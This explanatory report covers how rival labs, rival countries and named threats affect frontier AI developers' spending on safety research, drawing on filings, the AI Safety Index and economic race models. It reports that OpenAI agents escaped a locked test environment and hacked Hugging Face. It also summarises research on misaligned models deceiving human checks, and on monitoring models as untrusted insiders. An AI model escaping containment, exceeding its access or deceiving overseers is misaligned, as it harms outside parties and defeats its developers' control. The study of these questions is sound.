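# How rivals and named threats affect investment in AI safety research and evaluation

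## What do "rival", "threat" and "safety investment" mean?

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three also pay for AI safety work, which includes research, tests and precautions that keep a model from causing serious harm or show in time whether it could. Most of this work was still voluntary at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, so company managers largely decide how much of it to do. Managers and staff often explain their decisions by pointing to a competitor, to China, to hackers, or to a model that went beyond its instructions. These explanations alone don't establish whether any of these factors changes what a company spends, which is harder to determine.

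A developer first pretrains a model on a vast amount of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months. The developer then refines the model, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), a method that rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others, and finally releases it to customers or the public. A company can slow down at any of these steps. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, kept a large RL run on hold until 28 August and delayed the release of a model called Astra.

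### Rivals and threats

Discussions of AI competition often don't distinguish between companies and countries. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses a definition in which developers "or state-like actors" race for strategic or economic advantage. But different people make the decisions in each, and they have different things to lose. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. A government considering safety rules worries that they will slow its own industry while other countries go without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both trade-offs.

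A rival country therefore affects a developer's budget indirectly, through what the developer's own government permits or demands, or through what its executives believe about world politics. Anthropic argues in a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI, and warns against making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The distinction between rival companies and rival countries is not always clear, since China's progress also takes the form of products. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, reported a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing alone would give the lead to China, whose freely downloadable models were closing the gap.

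Threats can usefully be divided by who intends the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, distinguishes misuse from misalignment. Misuse occurs when a person instructs a model to do damage against the developer's wishes, for example when a hacker uses it to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the model itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, though the paper defines "knowingly" very broadly. A misaligned model might give wrong answers that pass human checking even though it has the information to give better ones.

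OpenAI also separated misuse from misalignment in its planning for Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It noted that unauthorised actions by the model are a danger during internal development as well as after release. Fear of misuse would therefore tend to concentrate safety work around the release, while fear of misalignment gives a company reason to spend on safety throughout training.

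A danger becomes a named threat once people can point to it in a test result, an incident or a threshold that the company has written down. The naming can matter by itself. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking ability, though the model was presumably just as capable the day before. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools, while the general rule for its strongest models covered only RL training and evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

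People also describe rival countries as threats, which makes the word "threat" ambiguous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in a January 2026 essay that AI might seize power, that autocratic states might use it for repression and that individuals might use it to create biological weapons. Semafor summarised his advice as saying that democracies must move fast to outpace the autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The autocracies are the reason to move fast, while bioweapons and uncontrolled AI are the reasons to be careful. Anyone testing the claim that "threats raise safety investment" therefore needs to specify which threat they mean.

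### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or calendar time that a developer gives to making AI systems safe or to finding out whether they are. It covers roughly five kinds of work:

- alignment research, which aims to make a model behave as its developers and users intend;
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer;
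- evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold;
- monitoring, which means watching a model's reasoning and actions while it runs, to catch unwanted behaviour;
- security, which keeps outsiders from stealing a model and limits what the model can reach.

Shah and colleagues propose different safety work for misuse and misalignment. For misuse, they start by evaluating whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, they add safeguards such as training it to refuse harmful requests, admitting only vetted users and guarding the model's files. For misalignment, they start with better human and automated oversight during training. As a second line of defence, the company treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions. Interpretability can strengthen these measures. A company that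 grows more worried about hackers and less worried about its own model could therefore move staff from misalignment work to misuse work without changing its total safety budget.

Safety investment is hard to define precisely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, includes in responsible development a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project that fails a high bar of safety. Such decisions may not appear in a budget. Some spending labelled as safety may also serve another purpose. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research (work to make models more powerful). He points out that outsiders have difficulty telling the two kinds of research apart, and that legitimate safety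 research can advance capability. A competitor might therefore lead a company to spend more on "safety" simply because part of that work improves its product.

Safety investment is also hard to compare because it is reported in different units. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new precautions had involved a two-week pause in some RL training, a great deal of engineering work, and monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covered. There is no standard way to convert these into a common unit. Public pledges and proposals also use different units. Gan recalls that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote to alignment, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, while Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's promise referred to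 a fixed stock of computing power, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it acquired more chips.

Measures of safety investment can move in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical company spends $100 million on safety in its first year, releases four models and tests each for ten weeks. A competitor then appears, and in the second year the company spends $200 million, releases twelve models and tests each for four weeks. Its safety budget has doubled and its total testing time has risen from 40 weeks to 48, but the testing time per model has fallen from ten weeks to four. A larger staff with better tools may find as much in four weeks as the old one found in ten, so neither the budget nor the testing time is enough to tell whether the company has become less careful.

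### What would the company have spent otherwise?

The causal question is what the same developer would have spent on safety, at the same moment, without the rival or the threat. Askell and colleagues, for example, argue that competitive pressure can lead companies to invest less in responsible development than they otherwise would. This alternative cannot be observed, and it can be defined in several ways. The company might have no competitor, a competitor a year behind instead of a month, or one that is just as close but takes more care. Whether Google DeepMind would test for longer if OpenAI did not exist is a different question from whether it would do so if OpenAI also tested for longer. For a threat, the alternative might be that the danger is absent, or that it is present but nobody has noticed it.

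OpenAI's pause illustrates the difficulty. In July 2026, several of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI gave this incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as reasons for its new precautions, and said that rapid progress in its internal research had added urgency. Without the break-in, Astra's test results might have led to the same pause, a shorter one, or none.

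Testimony from inside the companies helps somewhat. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, and Axios reported the signatories' view that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single lab from slowing alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does. Insiders know what their managers worry about, but they also have an interest in the answer, because a rival is a convenient excuse for going fast. A general statement that no lab can slow down alone also doesn't show how many weeks of testing were lost because of a rival.

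### How a rival or a threat could act

The most familiar way a rival affects safety investment is through time pressure. Careful development usually takes longer, which hurts a company if being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues write that the first company may gain customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They concede that latecomers often do better, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and see the market and the regulations more clearly. A rival gives a company little reason to hurry when being first brings little advantage. A threat can have the opposite effect to time pressure by giving the company a reason to stop and check.

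Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less incentive to trade safety for speed when the next company is far behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews some of the formal race models of how the prize for arriving first weakens safety incentives. A lead gives the company time for extra testing, but it may prefer to use that time to get further ahead.

Competition also changes how much money firms have to spend. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of an AI provider and the firms that build on its technology, finds that competition can lead those firms to compete on safety. Competition also lowers their profits, which limits how much they can invest overall. A threat could have a similarly mixed effect on revenue if it made customers willing to pay for safeguards but kept the most profitable model off the market.

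Most buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model for themselves, so they may rely on the developer's reputation. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and warns investors that a failure could damage business customers' trust. This gives a developer a commercial reason to invest in safety, though perhaps mainly in the parts that outsiders notice.

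Something similar applies to hiring. The State of AI, drawing on a Wall Street Journal interview, reports that a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and then found the safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors were advancing. His account includes both effects of rivalry, since a safety programme helps a company recruit but comes under pressure when companies compete over models. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to *appear* to live up to its values in order to keep its staff. If so, some of the company's safety spending may serve to maintain appearances.

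Finally, governments react to both rivals and threats. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software. According to Axios, the news pushed the Trump administration into the role of gatekeeper for the industry. A government in that role can insist on more tests, but it may want faster releases if it is preoccupied with China. The law can also hinder precautions that companies would be willing to take together. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that fear of antitrust action deters American labs from cooperating on safety, and that regulators could read an agreement to pause development as an illegal restriction of output.

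One rival can affect safety investment through several of these routes at once, both increasing and decreasing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, and calls for evidence from the particular setting.

### Why rivalry and safety spending can rise together

If competition among developers intensified over two years while their safety budgets grew, rivalry might have caused the budget growth, but the industry's expansion could have caused both. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its computing and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Such rapid growth attracts competitors and also pays for more safety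 researchers.

Safety spending, or its share of a developer's resources, can also change for reasons unrelated to rivals. Gan assumes for his baseline that a developer gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research. Applying that percentage to Anthropic's expenses, purely as an illustration, gives a safety bill of about $117 million in the first half of 2025 and $448 million a year later. The bill almost quadruples without anyone at the company having reconsidered safety or looked at a competitor. The share given to safety may also fall when a developer gains customers and needs more of its chips to serve them, even if it has no rival.

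Better models are another possible common cause. A model that can find software flaws is worth more to customers, which increases competition, but it is also more dangerous if criminals use it, so it needs more testing and monitoring. Researchers could try to separate these influences by looking for a change in spending soon after a particular event while growth continued as before, or by comparing developers that grew at the same pace but faced rivals of different strength. Both methods require companies' internal figures, and outsiders know little about how most advanced models are built, tested and protected.

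## How much do AI companies spend on safety, and can anyone check?

No frontier developer appears to publish an annual total for its safety spending. Outsiders instead have to rely on the accounts companies file when they sell shares, their answers to questionnaires, the research they publish and the grades experts give them. These sources are useful, but they measure different things and sometimes conflict on which companies are improving.

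### Company accounts

Financial accounts would be the most reliable source, because a company that misstates its spending to investors risks legal trouble. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gave the public a rare look at a frontier developer's finances.

Anthropic has three main costs, none of them specific to safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The cost of revenue is what the company spends to run Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly computing power for training and studying new models, plus the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling the product. Alignment and interpretability researchers presumably fall under research and development, together with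 the colleagues who make Claude more capable, while some monitoring of customers may fall under the cost of revenue. These categories therefore don't show how much Anthropic spends on safety, though the filing runs to several hundred pages and may contain narrower safety figures.

The accounts also don't show how Anthropic divides its chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the company treats computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers. This gap matters more than the missing budget line, because Anthropic is shorter of chips than of money. It held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, as Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, and earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months. But the company admits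 that customers want more computing power than it has. A safety team that wants to run a large experiment therefore competes with paying customers and other teams' training runs, so its share of the chips would reveal more about the company's priorities than its salary bill would.

Regulators do press companies for detail. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that officials may ask a company to clarify its accounting policies, expand on its risks or spell out its contracts. On 2 November Anthropic filed an amended S-1 that filled in most of the blanks left in the first, including its third-quarter results and $895.4 billion of contractual obligations. Such questions serve investors, who want to know what the company earns and owes but have less obvious use for the split between alignment and capability research.

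Muppidi and Hirsch count 94 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" as well as competition and a shortage of chips. A long list of dangers isn't evidence of spending on them, since companies also list risks to protect themselves if something goes wrong. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company to investors. If he is right, a developer has reason to understate its safety effort in a prospectus and to overstate it on a recruitment page or in a policy essay.

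### Staff numbers

Researchers can also ask the companies directly. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, sent nine companies a 35-question survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In one question, the institute asked each company to describe its technical safety teams and say roughly how many full-time researchers and engineers were in them.

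Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a team size, which was "10+". That team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its safeguards, so the figure doesn't show how many people work on longer-term research. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, from interpretability to tests of dangerous capabilities, without saying how many people work on them. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their sizes. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz. Its survey answer is compatible with a hundred safety researchers, which would be less than 2 percent of that workforce, or with five hundred, which would be more than 9 percent.

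OpenAI has volunteered some figures. Its non-profit foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", and promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year. OpenAI also set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. The larger sum covers medicine as well as AI safety, and neither figure shows how much OpenAI's own safety teams receive.

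### A share of what?

A safety budget means little without something to compare it with. Total computing power is an obvious choice, but companies use it for very different purposes. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) separates the final training run, which produces the model that customers use, from all the work before it. That work includes experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases.

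Two researchers writing for the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. Companies rarely disclose such figures, but two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year, and Z.ai $216 million.

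To estimate the share of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided the number of calculations in each run by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplied by the chip's hourly rental price. They had to guess how efficiently the companies used their chips and what they paid for them, so they repeated the process 50,000 times with different values. The middle estimate was 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. These estimates are quite uncertain. One MiniMax model, Hailuo 02, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and excluding the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent.

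Most safety research falls in the large remainder, since it consists of experiments, tests and models that nobody intends to sell. Comparing a company's safety spending with only the cost of its latest training run therefore makes safety's share look larger than it is.

Anthropic's accounts can be used for a worked example. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $1.20 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. The example assumes that safety research again received Gan's 5 percent, but of this narrower total. The last row also assumes that final training runs took a tenth of the total, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

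| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed safety compute | $60 million | $297 million |
| Compared with training, research and internal use | 5% | 5% |
| Compared with all computing and infrastructure | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Compared with revenue | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Compared with final training runs | 50% | 50% |

In this example Anthropic follows the same rule in both years, yet its safety spending falls by almost two thirds as a share of revenue and rises by more than a quarter as a share of the computing bill. A critic could correctly cite the first figure, and a supporter the second. Safety's share of revenue fell because revenue grew fourteenfold. Its share of the computing bill rose because Anthropic chose to use more of its computing power for research and less for customers, as a proportion of the total.

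The amount counted as safety spending depends just as much on the definition. The example counts only research, and adding the computing power used for monitoring could change the total a great deal. Anyone who claims that a rival has pushed down a company's safety share should at least show that the share falls under more than one definition.

### Counting publications

Published research is easier to count than spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) covers every item on the research blogs of OpenAI and Anthropic and in Google DeepMind's index of publications. There were 59 posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023.

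Finke used Gemini-Flash-3, a Google model, to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted items with a safety probability above one half as safety research, then fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety research changed over time.

OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Anthropic's fell, which Finke calls a "very robust downwards trend" and the biggest surprise in the data. The study's curves for these shares have wide margins of error, so they don't give a dependable percentage for each company. Finke nonetheless concludes that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023, and that people judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

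If the curves measured safety effort, they would be evidence about how companies respond to threats. Finke considers OpenAI's increase the rational response to its models becoming more powerful. But Anthropic's models were also becoming more powerful, so growing danger alone cannot explain why OpenAI's curve rose while Anthropic's fell.

It is doubtful that these shares measure effort. In a cross-posted version of the study, Finke describes it as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to the thing of interest. The main weakness is that every item counts the same, although a paper in an index is very different from a post on a company's front page. OpenAI also seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. With an average of about six OpenAI posts a year, one misclassified title can move that year's share by some 17 percentage points. The decline in Anthropic's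 share may only mean that the people who build its products have started to write more.

One reader of the cross-post pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety articles appear only on a separate alignment site, which the program had not searched, and Finke agreed that a second version should include it. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini language models, which makes its safety share look small. The same reader also objected that companies keep most of their research on improving language models secret, which is probably the most serious of these problems.

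Secrecy can make a company seem to respond to rivals by doing more safety research when it is only publishing less of its other work. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 projects in a year, ten of them on safety. It publishes eight of the safety projects and eight of the other 90, so safety makes up half of its published research but a tenth of its work. If a competitor then catches up and the laboratory holds back four of its capability papers, safety rises to two thirds of what it publishes. An outside observer would think the laboratory had turned towards safety, although it had only become more secretive.

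### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index, whose staffing question drew so few answers, casts a wider net. The edition of summer 2026 grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, which covers a company's tests of its current models and the access it gives to outside testers;
- current harms, including scores on standard safety tests, serious incidents and military use;
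- safety frameworks, the published policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards;
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling models that match or exceed human abilities;
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing, which also takes in a company's stance on regulation.

The institute's staff gathered the evidence up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven experts graded it. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, which run from A+ to F. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for three of the domains.

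| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
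| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in the accompanying text. The top three companies are the same as in the previous edition, from winter 2025. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Some of their answers concern time, a form of safety investment that the accounts leave out. Two companies said that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to a model before release was "more than two weeks", the middle of five options. OpenAI said that outside safety tests finished only after its staff were using the model widely. The panel noted that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people to cause harm.

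The index discusses rivals most in its findings on safety frameworks. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of the new versions make precautions depend on what competitors do. One reviewer objected that Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on its competitors' behaviour, and that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another pointed out that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. The institute fears that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

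The companies' own rules include exceptions that refer to rivals, which is better evidence of rivals' influence than a low grade would be. But the exceptions show only what the companies permit themselves to do. A company could keep one for years without using it, while its safety budget grew.

A more basic problem with using the index to measure investment is that the institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it. The institute says it struggles to tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft because they rarely publish this. A company that did careful work in private would receive a poor grade. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, so part of its fall may reflect less disclosure rather than worse practice.

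The grades also depend on what the institute values. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A developer could spend heavily on alignment and still lose credit for rejecting the ban. The experts are independent of the companies, and their criticism of the leaders is too specific to dismiss as campaigning. But they are judging how responsibly a company behaves by the institute's standards, so their grades should not serve as an estimate of spending.

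### Two statistics to avoid

Two widely repeated figures on AI companies' safety work cannot be traced to a primary source, and readers should not rely on them. One is that safety has fallen from 12 to 6 percent of the companies' research budgets. The other, sometimes credited to the American policy research organisation RAND, is that rivalry has cut the time companies spend on testing by 40 to 60 percent.

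It is hard to see how anyone outside the companies could have calculated that safety's share of research spending fell from 12 to 6 percent. They would need several developers' safety and research budgets for at least two years, with safety defined the same way throughout. The institute could not get most of its respondents to say even how many people work on their safety teams. A fall in the share also would not mean that any company had cut its safety spending. Anthropic's research and development costs grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. A safety budget that started at 12 percent of those costs could have grown to two and a half times its size over that year and still ended at 6 percent.

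The second figure is even harder to establish because it is an estimate of how much of a change rivalry caused. A researcher with the dates of enough tests could show that companies now spend half as long testing each model as they used to. To attribute the difference to rivalry, the researcher would also have to rule out faster testing tools, larger teams and smaller updates that need less checking. The figure is credited to RAND, which would add weight if a report explained how those other causes were ruled out, but the credit leads to no identifiable study.

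## Why do most race models predict that a rival reduces safety?

Companies publish so little about their safety spending that much of the argument that rivalry reduces safety rests on theory. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models in which several developers race towards a powerful AI and each decides how careful to be. These models can show when a company would have reason to cut its safety work, but not that any real company has done so. Most race models assume that safety slows a developer down, that money for safety has to come out of money for speed, or that the winner takes most of the rewards, and so they predict that a rival makes developers less careful. The prediction is weaker when these assumptions are relaxed.

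### Caution as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, describe a simple model of a race that papers on AI competition still cite. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and builds its AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't reduce the risk of disaster, because only the winner builds an AI.

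A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity is high if the winner will take the whole market and low if the runner-up can still run a profitable business, so it need not involve any ill feeling.

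Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.4 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48. If it cuts its own safety to just under 0.6, it wins and its expected payoff is almost 0.6. The follower therefore prefers to cut, and the leader has to lower its own safety to stay in front.

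This continues until the leader's safety has fallen to 0.5. To win from there, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would give it an expected value slightly under 0.3. Losing gives it 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it no longer has a reason to cut. More generally, if the leader has safety s and a lead of d, and the level of enmity is e, the follower gains by undercutting whenever s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore settles at a safety level of d/e, capped at 1. The table shows the leader's safety for different leads and levels of enmity. The probability of disaster is one minus the figure shown.

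| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Safety falls as enmity between the teams grows or as the lead shrinks, and halving the lead lowers safety as much as doubling the enmity. Only the leader's distance from the next team matters, not its own skill. If two teams are equally capable, any enmity between them leads both to take no precautions at all. This result is so extreme because the slightest advantage in score decides the race. If luck also played a part, a small cut in safety would improve a team's chances only slightly.

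How much safety teams choose also depends on how much it slows them down. In this race, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by a full unit. If it lowered the score by only half a unit, the follower would have to cut its safety twice as far to close the same gap. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would then double from 0.2 to 0.4. If safety didn't lower the score at all, every team would choose the maximum. Some kinds of safety work probably slow a team more than others. Ten weeks of tests before a release delay the product, whereas monitoring can run while customers use the model. Better testing tools could shorten the delay and so protect safety much as a longer lead does.

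### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also model races with more than two teams, and races in which teams know less about each other. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, but when µ is high it may be several points better or worse than its rivals, so skill decides the race. Risk falls as µ rises. When µ is close to zero, skimping on safety is almost the only way to win, and teams take no precautions.

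The reason extra teams increase the danger is clearest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If n teams all choose the same level of safety, s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). An additional team makes every other team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while cutting safety still raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount.

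The next table gives the probability of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

In this table, knowing more about teams' capabilities never makes the race safer. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. If they know everyone's capability, even a very strong team takes risks when a rival is close behind. The 2013 paper described AI researchers as close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now have a much better idea of where they stand, since they publish test results and use each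 other's products.

Both patterns have exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of only 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if everyone's capability is public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because the best of five teams is more likely to be a strong one that sees no need to take risks. To use the model, a regulator would therefore need to know how much speed a company gains by skipping precautions, which nobody has measured well.

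### One budget for speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited money and other resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while investing in safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

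This model comes closest of the race models to describing a safety budget. As more firms join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. If the industry's total resources stay the same, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. As a hypothetical example, two firms with $5 billion each might spend 40 percent on speed, leaving $6 billion for safety. If four firms shared the same $10 billion and each spent 60 percent on speed, only $4 billion would remain.

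When enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda, in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20, and a 40 percent chance of giving the winner a prize of 10. On average, the winner loses 8 and every other firm loses 12. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather do it itself. The example assumes that a firm could not make the catastrophe less likely by leaving the race.

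The same reasoning could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in building it. Bueno de Mesquita says in the article that such requests need not come from public spirit, because rules that bind every firm relieve each one of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Until such a rule exists, a company can sincerely want it and still spend less on safety than it would require.

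The fixed pool of resources is the model's least realistic assumption. Developers' budgets have been growing fast, and a new competitor often brings its own investors instead of dividing existing funds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also examine what happens when each firm has more to spend. AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the danger because each firm can invest in both safety and speed. Once there are so many firms that reaching AGI has become a net loss, extra resources increase the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry of two or three developers and reduce it in an industry of ten, although the number at which the effect reverses depends on the model's assumptions.

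### Watching a rival and responding

In both of these models, each developer chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model therefore cannot watch each other or coordinate over time. Real companies can do both. For example, OpenAI knows when Anthropic releases an AI model and can speed up or slow down in response.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances independently at a steady rate, slower than the firms' maximum speed. Both firms are safe as long as neither firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. Once one does, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own capability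 rises and less as its rival's does.

Whether the firms race depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur when development is ahead of safety. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. A firm that races exceeds the speed of safety progress by 1 − g. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both matched the speed of safety progress. If one firm alone slows to that speed, it loses the profit from its own extra progress while its rival's still lowers its profit, so its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α.

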